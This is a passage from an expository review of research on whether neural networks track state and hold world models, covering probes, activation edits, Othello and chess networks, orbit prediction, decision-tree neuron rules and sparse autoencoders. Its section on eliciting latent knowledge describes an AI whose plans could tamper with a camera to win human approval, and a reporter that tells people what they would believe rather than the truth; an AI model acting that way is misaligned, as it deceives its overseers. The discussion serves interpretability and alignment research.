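Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a more systematic method in networks they trained to follow shuffles. Each network read up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and had to output the resulting order after each one.

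Suppose three cups stand in the order A, B, C, and someone swaps the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second, then the first and third. The first two swaps together move the front cup to the back, and the last two together move the back cup to the front. Combining these two results returns the cups to their original order. A network can combine moves in the same way, doubling the number combined at each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.

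Results from probes and interventions both fit this doubling pattern. Some of the networks also used a shortcut, first computing whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. Networks with the shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences. All the networks became much less accurate beyond a certain length, usually close to the longest they had trained on.

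These networks do combine changes across layers, but they don't simulate the shuffle one move at a time either. Many of their intermediate results describe a rearrangement of the cups rather than their order. A network that combines moves in pairs wouldn't show the earlier contents, so the search for them in CodeLlama's earlier layers can't rule out this method. The peach errors are better evidence that CodeLlama doesn't combine changes properly, because they show that it doesn't account for the order of events.

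The two tasks also differ in how they identify objects. In the box task, each change names the object it affects, so the last sentence about the key is enough to locate it. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model therefore has little need to keep a running record. In the shuffling task, an instruction such as "Swap the first and second cups" identifies the cups by position, so which cups it moves depends on the earlier swaps. The shuffling networks were also trained on the correct order after every move, whereas CodeLlama wasn't trained on the box task. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

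*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks such tasks by the kind of change involved.

| Kind of change | Example with the robot |
|---|---|
| A value that never changes | The key fits the door |
| A new value replaces the old one | The door is now locked |
| The new value depends on the old one | Someone turned the lock to its other position |
| Two things exchange values | The two keys changed places |

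GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the first two kinds. Their accuracy on the other two fell to chance once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The box task belongs mostly to the second kind, and shuffling to the last.

### Writing the state down

A left-to-right network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many changes it can apply in sequence before it produces a word. Written reasoning relaxes this limit. If the model writes "the door is now unlocked", those words become part of its input, and it can use all its layers again for the next event. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes such text as both extra computation and a lasting record that later computation may ignore.

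Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning also helps by shortening the stretch over which the model has to preserve the signal linking a removal to a particular box. That signal fades as more changes follow.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured the longest sequence of swaps a model could follow. Turning on reasoning raised this limit in 12 of 13 models, with a median increase of 4.6 times. A model can also carry the state internally instead of in words. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained a model to feed internal states back into itself, and this model did better than one that reasoned in text on sequences longer than those in its training.

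### Whether models use the state they write

A model could write down an accurate state and then not use it in later steps. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested this by replacing intermediate values in models' written reasoning with random ones. The models calculated from the new values, even though the earlier steps had led to different ones, much as a program would after someone changed a variable.

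*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) made a similar edit to the activations of models trained to write out each state. The next state then followed from the edited state and the actual next move, and a different move changed the result accordingly. The Othello experiments edited the board but did not then play a move from it.

A test on models that answer questions about physical scenes is less convincing. In *World Models in Words* (2026), editing one variable in a written description, such as the direction of a force, changed closed models' answers 84 percent of the time. But the models were asked whether the edit changed the answer, which encourages them to change it, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the new answers were right.

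In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small Qwen models archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. The models occasionally received a message that a file's lock had switched, but were not told whether the file was now locked or unlocked. When Qwen3-8B had to answer directly, without reasoning, it was almost always right about locks that had not switched since the text last gave their setting. If a lock had switched an odd number of times since then, the model tended to give the old setting.

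When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, the share of its attempts that broke the rule fell from 23 percent to about 2 percent. To find out why, Mouseli and Moayedi held the agents' histories fixed at 400 points and varied what came just before the next command.

| Text before the command | Attempts on locked files, Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 40 |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 47 | 40 |
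| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 | 16 |
| The model's own reasoning | 6 | 4 |

An accurate state helps, but much less than the model's own reasoning. This reasoning evidently also connects the state to the rule about which files the agent may move.

The agents followed this reasoning even when it was wrong. In 114 cases where a file was locked, Qwen3-8B never moved the file when it used its own reasoning. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for a history in which the file was unlocked, the model moved the file in 43 cases. But editing only the statements about locks changed whether it moved the file in just one case.

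That seems to conflict with the experiment on intermediate values. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that a model reading a finished piece of reasoning mostly follows the answer stated in it, which could reconcile the two results. The models in the experiment on values still had to calculate the rest, whereas the reasoning in the file task already contained a plan when the researchers edited the locks. Models may therefore use a written state for steps they still have to work out and largely ignore it once they have reached a conclusion.

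Written states also go out of date, as a graph does when nobody updates it. In 75 cases, an agent's notes correctly described a file as unlocked, and the agent then received a message that the file's lock had switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when it could not. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21.

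The model may also use more than the words of its written reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied activations from single words of a model's reasoning about a maths problem into a run where the model answered directly. This sometimes led to the right answer even when the written reasoning was wrong.

### What a failed probe leaves open

The global probes in the box task tested whether a weighted sum of the model's activations at a single token could recover the contents of all seven boxes. They could miss a record that was spread across tokens or stored in a different form. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network represented them as "mine" or "yours".

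A record could also be spread over several tokens. Tang and colleagues tried other tokens near the end of the text, but only one at a time. Dai and Fan replaced the activations for many consecutive tokens at once. They gave models a row of identical items to count and swapped in the activations for the last eight to twelve items of another row. In 10 of 13 cases, one model continued exactly from the other row's count. Changing the count that a probe could read at the final token had almost no effect on the answer.

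They made the same kind of replacement in Gemma 4 26B, at the last swap in a history of moving objects. The model's reported locations shifted towards those in the other history in 28 to 59 percent of questions, depending on the setting, compared with 13 to 39 percent for a sham replacement. When the model reasoned before answering, it reread the text and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

So CodeLlama may have a fuller record of the boxes than the probes detected. But its mistakes with the two pills appear in its answers, without any probe. If those answers relied on an accurate record of all seven boxes, it would have listed the second pill.

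## Is the state that probes find what drives a network's behaviour?

If a network chooses its outputs using a record of the state, it should accept the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state. For example, the same things can happen next whether a robot unlocks a door before or after picking up a cup. When two histories lead to different states, the network should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

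*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two tests that need no probe. The *compression* test gives a network two histories that reach the same state and checks whether it accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test uses histories that reach different states, and measures what share of the differences the network makes between them are real (precision) and what share of the real differences it makes (recall).

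Both tests check many steps ahead, because checking only the next move can be misleading. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the grid, would still choose a legal next move in more than 99 percent of states, because the columns are rarely full.

### Taxi routes and Othello

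Vafa and colleagues trained three networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from only shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and the third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100 percent of the time, and linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection with 91 to 99 percent accuracy. For new pairs of places, the first network produced the shortest possible route 97 percent of the time.

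The table also includes the two original versions of Othello-GPT. For the last column, the researchers replaced about one in ten of each network's choices with a random legal one, then counted the routes or games it still completed without an illegal move.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall | Valid despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.08 |
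| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.97 |

The first two taxi networks behave as if they had no consistent map, although a probe can read the taxi's position from their activations.

The third network's compression score of 0.50 may reflect only rare errors, because the test samples 30 continuations and a single mismatch in any of them counts as a failure. If each continuation were 40 turns long and mismatches were independent, a network that went wrong on one turn in 1,700 would fail about half the time. When the researchers compared only the next turn, this network scored 100 percent.

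But the model's errors don't look random. The researchers drew the street map implied by its routes, and the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have to pass over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The Othello network that does well on this test is the one trained on random games. When researchers edited its internal board state, its moves changed as the rules predict, so the evidence from editing agrees with the evidence from probes.

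### What a network learns next

A network might use a record of the state only for the task it was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this with an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when its examples would allow several. The researchers train the network a little further on a small, made-up task in which the right answer depends only on the state, then look at its answers to new inputs. They repeat this with many such tasks. Despite its name, the method doesn't read activations.

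Suppose a door starts locked and every turn of the key switches the lock. Four inputs then lead to two states.

| Input | State |
|---|---|
| A: one turn | unlocked |
| B: three turns | unlocked |
| C: two turns | locked |
| D: four turns | locked |

In task 1, the right answer is 1 for "unlocked" and 0 for "locked". In task 2, it is the other way round. After seeing a few other examples of each task, a network might give these answers:

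| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first measure is how often the network *respects* states, meaning that it gives the same answer to inputs in the same state. A and B share a state, as do C and D. Comparing each pair on two tasks gives four comparisons, and three of them match, so the score is 0.75.

The second is whether it *distinguishes* states, by giving different answers to inputs in different states. Four pairs of inputs are in different states (A with C, A with D, B with C and B with D), which gives eight comparisons across the two tasks. In task 2, B wrongly gets the same answer as C and D. The answers differ in the other six comparisons, so the score is 6/8, also 0.75.

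A network needs to do well on both measures, because one that gave every input the same answer would score 1 for respecting states but 0 for distinguishing them. A network that grouped the inputs by length, with A and C as short and B and D as long, would score 0 for respecting states and 0.5 for distinguishing them.

In the real experiments, the researchers give each state a random label and report scores where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They used Othello and a much simpler world where an agent steps left or right along a line of five positions. The table compares transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that carries a running summary from one symbol to the next. The "untrained" networks learned the made-up tasks from scratch.

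| Network | Line, respects / distinguishes | Othello, respects / distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on sequences | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on sequences | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |

Learning to predict Othello moves did not help the transformer treat identical boards alike on new tasks, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The trained networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it wrote frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to recover just enough of the board to find the legal moves.

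The random labels make this a severe test. Two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels, so a network scores lower if it treats similar boards alike, even though doing so would be sensible for most real tasks. Still, networks that scored better were also better at learning more natural tasks, such as judging which colour has more discs.

The result is consistent with the successful edits to Othello-GPT's board representation. A network can use that representation to choose moves and still learn a new task mainly from whatever information is easiest to read from its activations. After this training, that information may be the set of legal moves.

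More than one description of the state may be readable from the same activations, and an ordinary probe doesn't show which one the network uses. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) narrows the options by comparing two probes. Jin and Rinard trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, showing it only the grids before and after each program ran. They compared a probe for the true grids in between with a probe for the grids that different rules would have produced. If the probe for the true grids does better under suitable conditions, some of its success must come from what the model learned about the true rules. They found evidence of this, but the method doesn't test whether the model uses those grids when it writes a program.

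### A false law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other problems:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler's laws do, would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

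They then trained it further to give the force on a planet. Its predictions for our solar system were poor, even though the researchers had supplied 1 percent of the true forces as examples. Next, using 10,000 solar systems, they ran a *symbolic regression* on the forces the network predicted. This is a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. In five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

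This kind of search always returns some formula, so the strange results probably mean that no simple law fits the network's predictions, rather than that the network was computing a cosine of a cosine. The comparison is also slightly unfair. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network could not have calculated the exact force from positions alone, whereas the comparison model was given the masses. But this doesn't explain why distance is missing from the formulas, since it can be calculated from positions.

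Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. The symbols didn't indicate that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so the network had to learn the layout of space from the orbits. It learned the layout only roughly, and the best linear map from its vectors for the bins to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't compute distances reliably from such imprecise positions.

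They used a simpler simulation of a single planet and changed the training in three ways. First, they supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. This caused small errors to build up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, so they also added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught it to cope with imperfect input. With these two changes, the network predicted more accurately than the binned version, but probes found the shape of the ellipse more clearly than the force. Finally, they let the network see only the two most recent positions.

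| Positions the network can see | R² of probes for force | R² of probes for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Some simple physics suggests why two positions make such a difference. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at a constant speed. The network can compute them as a weighted sum of its inputs, so it mostly has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and extend the curve. Fitting an ellipse gave more accurate predictions over long stretches, so selecting networks for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's version.

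Even when a network predicts accurately, seemingly minor training choices can determine which of several adequate descriptions it forms. The original failure therefore doesn't show that transformers can't represent Newton's force. But the researchers had to know that two positions were enough, which is a good part of Newton's insight.

The evidence for the Newtonian network comes only from linear probes. Liu and colleagues did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of training the network on new tasks, or edit the force represented in its activations to see whether the predicted path changes to match. Their simulated sun also had the same gravitational strength in every orbit, so the network never had to infer a mass.

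### Chess games designed to cause mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested the link between the board a probe decodes and the moves a network makes by trying to make chess networks fail. They trained 24 transformers, one for each combination of six game collections and four training methods. Three collections contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million games that people had played online. The networks learned either to predict the next symbol of a game, as is usual, or to spread their probability over all the legal options. The researchers used each of these objectives both alone and with a linear board probe trained together with the network.

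A single illegal reply to a legal game shows that a network isn't sound. The researchers started from 1,000 openings and had an opponent play white against each network. The opponent made only legal moves but could choose them to provoke illegal replies. The table shows the results for the network trained to predict the next symbol in 10 million random games. On ordinary test games, 99.86 percent of its moves were legal.

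| How the opponent chooses a move | Games in which the network fails (%) | Fails by playing an illegal move (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The move the network thinks most likely | 17.2 | 6.0 |
| At random | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| The move the network thinks least likely | 51.6 | 25.6 |
| The move that causes the largest error in the board probe | 54.1 | 13.4 |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2 | 44.5 |

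In the rest of the failures, the network wrongly predicted the end of the game. This also breaks the rules, but it is weaker evidence about where the network places the pieces. Many networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, so some failures reflect game length.

None of the 24 networks was sound, though training on more games helped. The network trained on 16 million human games to predict the next symbol seemed the most robust, failing in just under 40 percent of games against the strongest attack. But when each game began with 60 random legal moves, it failed in 86 percent. Much of its apparent soundness had come from steering games towards familiar positions.

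If the board that the probe reads determined the network's moves, an opponent who confuses the probe should cause many illegal moves. In the table, that opponent causes far fewer than the one who aims directly for illegal replies. When the network did play an illegal move against the opponent who confuses the probe, the move would have been legal on the probe's board only 14 percent of the time. In the other cases, the network played a move that was illegal on the probe's board too.

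The researchers also compared two *gradients* at the network's last layer, one for the probe's error about the board and one for the network's error about the next symbol. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase an error. If both predictions relied on the same information, the two gradients should point in similar directions. They were nearly at right angles in every network, scoring between 0.966 and 1.000 on a measure where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

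This finding is weaker than it looks, because the activations contain 768 numbers and two random directions in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular. The gradients provide little evidence of a connection between the board and the next move at that layer, but they don't show that the network actively separates the two.

Training the probe together with the network gives stronger evidence. For the network in the table, this raised the probe's accuracy on the board's pieces from 88 to 100 percent but did not make the network's moves any safer, as the success rate of the strongest attack went from 97.2 to 97.6 percent.

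### Why edits can still work

The successful edits to Othello-GPT can be reconciled with these results because the two sets of experiments involve different parts of the network. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. After that layer, a transformer computes little more than a weighted sum for each possible output. This isn't enough to determine which moves are legal, because legality depends on combinations of squares, such as whether a rook's path is clear. If the network uses a board at all, it must do so earlier, and the board that is still readable in the last layer may be left over from that earlier computation.

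Work on Othello supports this explanation. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found in 2023 that Othello-GPT's internal board state affects its output only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game, and that its understanding of the board seems to develop in the middle layers. The first experiments that edited the internal board state covered those layers. Chawla and colleagues, working on variants of Othello, edited all eight layers at once but note that this may be more than necessary.

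The joint training is harder to dismiss. It adjusts every layer to improve the representation of the board in the final layer, so it could have improved the representation in the middle layers too. The network may have learned a representation of the board that only the probe uses.

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) edited a chess network with the same number of layers and activation size as Balogh and Jelasity's, but trained on about 94 million online games. The board was easiest to read in layers seven and eight of twelve. Like Karvonen, they tried to erase the piece that the network was about to move, but they measured how much of the network's probability went to moves that would be legal without that piece. The edit raised this share from 41 to 88.8 percent. A random change of the same size left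 the network's first choice the same in 98.75 percent of cases, so the edit's effect depends on its direction and not just its size.

Chess networks can therefore depend on a board that probes find. But editing that board raises the probability the network gives to illegal moves from 0.3 percent to about 11 percent. The strength of the edit also needs tuning, since a weak one has almost no effect and a very strong one produces nonsense. Adding the network's own activations from six symbols later in the same game worked much worse than using the probe's direction, with 62 percent of the probability on moves legal in the later position. Davis and colleagues also tried edits based on features from sparse autoencoders, and these barely improved on the 41 percent. Edits made with probes are also limited to properties that someone has labelled.

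Davis and colleagues also found that activations from games of equal length that reached the same board were more alike than activations from unrelated games, especially in the later layers. They take this as evidence that the network represents the board rather than the moves that led to it. However, two openings that lead to the same board often contain mostly the same moves in a different order, so even a network that only recorded the moves would show some similarity. A fairer comparison would use openings that share most of their moves but lead to different boards. Similar activations also don't guarantee the same continuations, which the compression test checks.

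Differences in training data explain some of the conflict. The Othello network that passes the compression test learned from random games, and the one that fails it learned from championship games, which are fewer and far less varied. But random games aren't enough by themselves, since the chess network in the table trained on 10 million of them. Chess also has more kinds of pieces and more special rules than Othello.

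The two kinds of experiment also measure success differently. Editing experiments average the effect of edits over many sampled boards, while an attacker searches for the worst case and needs only one failure in a game. The Othello edits still left occasional errors, and an opponent who could choose the boards would pick those that produce them. A network can therefore rely on its internal board for nearly every move and still be unsound. A more decisive experiment would attack a chess network until it is about to play an illegal move, check whether the board in its middle layers is wrong, and correct any error. If the correction removed the illegal move, the faulty board was the cause, but if the board was already right, the move had another cause.

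### A bag of heuristics

In Othello-GPT, that "something else" might be a large number of small rules. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, tried to work out how the network computes the board and how it gets from the board to legal moves. They found many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One of them, in simplified form, is:

*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent.*

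This rule is often right, because a disc on A4 can flip a line of discs to its right. But it checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not whose discs are on them, so it sometimes applies when it shouldn't. Other rules then counteract it, and the network usually reaches the right answer a few layers later. Lin and colleagues saw the network's estimate for a square rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were combining many imperfect rules.

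The second half of the network contains neurons that detect patterns on the board. A move to a given square is legal if at least one of 15 to 18 patterns is present, such as a line of opposing discs with the player's own disc at the far end. The board has 1,036 such patterns. In three of the middle and later layers, neurons that each promote a single move detect about 75 percent of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the fourth to seventh of the eight layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Each neuron therefore has a small effect, and the network adds many of these effects together. Switching off pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability by about 15 points, so those neurons mostly suppress moves. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corner squares are almost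 never legal early in the game.

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network is only a collection of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

Whether this counts against a world model depends on how one expects an algorithm to look inside a network. One reader replied to the post that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. If all the checks ran at once, as they do within a layer of a network, an observer could easily mistake them for unrelated rules. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. If it could, the list might be one algorithm run in parallel.

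Another reader pointed out that a transformer can't use one finished board to compute the next, so it has to work from half-finished information about the past, such as rules that are probably right.

*The Heuristics Hypothesis* goes further and argues that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of neural networks in general, and that networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. This idea fits Othello-GPT's correct moves on boards that no game can reach, since each local pattern on such a board may be familiar even though the whole board is new.

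Local rules are compatible with a world model. The robot's action table consists of three such rules, for picking up the key, unlocking the door and going through it, and they work together because they read and change the same set of facts. Othello-GPT seems to have something similar. Some of its rules help to fill in an internal board, others detect patterns in it, and editing the board changes the moves the network predicts. By the approximate criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, such a board can be a causal world model, whatever mixture of rules produces it.

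A bag of heuristics would be a poor substitute if its rules derived the next move from past moves without using the shared record. Some rules probably do this, such as those based on the move number. They may be harmless in ordinary games but fail when an opponent steers play into unusual positions.

Othello-GPT's rules are also narrower than a planner's, because they refer to particular squares, while a planner's unlocking rule covers every key and door. The network therefore has to learn the same fact separately for each part of the board, and it will learn least where it has seen the fewest examples. Something similar happens in chess. Davis and colleagues found that most of their network's rare illegal moves came immediately after a pawn promotion, which appears about once in every thousand symbols of its training data.

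## Can a network's own ontology be extracted and checked?

A probe can find only the categories that its labels describe. With the Othello and Sudoku networks, the most obvious labels worked poorly, but the games' short rules helped researchers guess better ones. Outside games, researchers may be unable to guess the right categories, and a failed probe doesn't show which labels to try next.

### A diamond on camera

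Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, call this problem *ontology identification*. A network predicts well using its own model, and people must work out how the parts of that model correspond to human concepts. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a video of the room and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve a plan if the predicted video shows the diamond in place, but a plan that tampers with the camera could produce the same video.

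If the predictor predicts the tampering, its internal values must reflect that somehow. Developers could therefore train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions about the diamond from those values. They can train it only on cases that people understand well enough to label, and two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's record into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* infers what a person would conclude from the video.

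| Is the diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened | yes | yes |
| A thief took it in view of the camera | no | no |
| A thief tampered with the camera, then took it | no | yes |

Only the last case separates the two, and people who see only the video would label it wrongly.

A probe is a simple reporter, so it can go wrong in the same way. If people label doors as locked or unlocked from camera images, a probe trained on those labels may detect whether a door looks locked to a person rather than whether it is locked. The Othello experiments avoid this problem because their labels come from a program that computes the true board.

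Penalising complexity may not favour the translator over the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the translator's complexity grows with that of the predictor's model. If the predictor models the world as atoms, translating its record into "there is a person in the room" could be more complex than imitating a human observer. None of the penalties that Christiano and colleagues consider rules out the human simulator in every case.

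They are most worried about "messy" mismatches, where the network's categories don't correspond to ours at all, even as finer or broader versions. Their examples are hypothetical and designed to make training methods fail, so these examples don't show how often real networks have such categories.

### Rules for single neurons

An extracted structure can be a readable summary that helps people understand the network, or a replacement that does part of the network's work while the rest runs as before. A readable result proves little by itself, as the false laws of gravity showed. Replacement is a harder test, and the role-and-filler equations for GPT-OSS passed it.

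*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tries both to extract the network's ontology and to check it. For each neuron, the researchers recorded its activations over 6,000 games and fitted a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, with at most four questions on any path. The questions could concern whether a square was mine, yours or empty, which move had just been played, and which discs had just flipped. The paths that end in a high activation give the neuron's rule. For example, a neuron might activate when C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine, which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal.

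In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced well-explained neurons across several layers with the corresponding trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead. The trees therefore preserve most of what those neurons contribute, though the researchers left the other neurons in place.

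The researchers also tested more finely, checking individual rules. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions where the move depended on that pattern with positions where it depended on the other. The table omits the 12 playable squares around the centre, where the results were weaker.

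| The move's probability falls below | Legal by the matched pattern (% of cases) | Legal by the other pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its original value | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| 5% | 23.9 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 7.7 | 0.8 |

The rules clearly pick out relevant neurons. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of predicting it.

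The researchers also chose the vocabulary. The method can't show whether a neuron without a good tree follows a rule with more than four conditions, responds by degrees, or tracks a category outside that vocabulary. Another experiment rules out a hidden duplicate of the board. After the researchers erased the directions that a linear probe used, a new probe's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, which is chance for three labels.

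### Features found without labels

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It turns a network's activations z into a long list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. In a common version,

f = max(0, Ez + b)

ẑ = Df

and training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations ẑ. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for one concept, which would give them a vocabulary they didn't choose.

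The early results on Othello were discouraging. In a 2024 test, an autoencoder with 1,024 features found only 9 of the 180 facts about squares that probes could detect. All nine concerned whether a square was empty. Using an earlier layer and a slightly different design raised the count to 33. The Othello network in that test was poorly trained, but another group got similar results on the original Othello-GPT.

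The penalty on active features may explain part of this. If three of the opponent's discs often appear in a row, describing them square by square takes three active features, while a single feature for the whole row incurs a smaller penalty. Training will then favour the single feature, even if the network stores the squares separately. The features therefore depend on the games and the penalty as well as on the network. Alternatively, the network's own units may be larger than squares. A low count would then reflect a mismatch with the human list rather than a failure to find the network's categories.

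Board games at least provide a list of known features to compare against, so Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) proposed them as a standard test in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to autoencoders, reporting that they separate combined features of the Othello board more robustly than linear probes, which mainly detect features that help with classification.

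Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had much more success with a six-layer network for a smaller board of 36 squares. Zhang trained an autoencoder for each layer, and also a *transcoder*, which uses sparse features to replace the part of a layer that processes each move's activations separately. With any one of these substituted into the network, its accuracy on legal moves stayed between 99.3 and 99.6 percent, compared with 99.62 percent originally.

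Zhang then fitted decision trees to the features, using about 700 facts about each position. The table shows the share of analysed features with a nearly exact rule, meaning an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines missed activations and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

| Layer | Transcoder features (%) | Autoencoder features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1 | 35.8 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
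| 4 | 4.9 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Some features in the early layers mean that nobody has played a certain square yet. Another responds when the board holds at least 28 discs and fewer than three moves are legal, which is roughly an endgame. Few people would have thought to train a probe for that combination. By the last layer, almost no feature has a short, exact description, although the replacement still works.

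Little accuracy is lost, but this doesn't quite establish Zhang's conclusion that the later layers hold complex representations. Zhang trained the features to keep the network's predictions right rather than to copy its activations, so they could produce the same moves in a different way from the network. Six edits to individual features changed the predictions as expected, but all six came from a single game. Between 13 and 20 percent of features seemed to require facts missing from the list of 700, and these features are probably the best place to look for categories that people haven't thought of.

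Replacement has been much harder in large language models. Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Even if researchers could extract a network's features perfectly, they would still have to find the rules that relate them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a network has to pass many features through a space with fewer dimensions. Three features in a two-dimensional space, for example, can't all be at right angles to each other, so a component that reads one also picks up some of another. The weights can therefore strongly connect two features that never occur together, and a researcher who reads the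 weights as rules would find relations that play no useful part in the network's behaviour.

### Graphs built by asking questions

Researchers can also ask a language model for facts and save the answers as triples. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) did this with GPT-4.1, starting from the engineer Vannevar Bush. A program asked the model for facts about Bush, picked out the new names in the answers, asked about those, and continued in this way for ten rounds. It then merged relations and classes with similar names, reducing 936,000 relations to 381,000 and 220,000 classes to 32,000. The resulting knowledge base had 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities and cost about $14,000.

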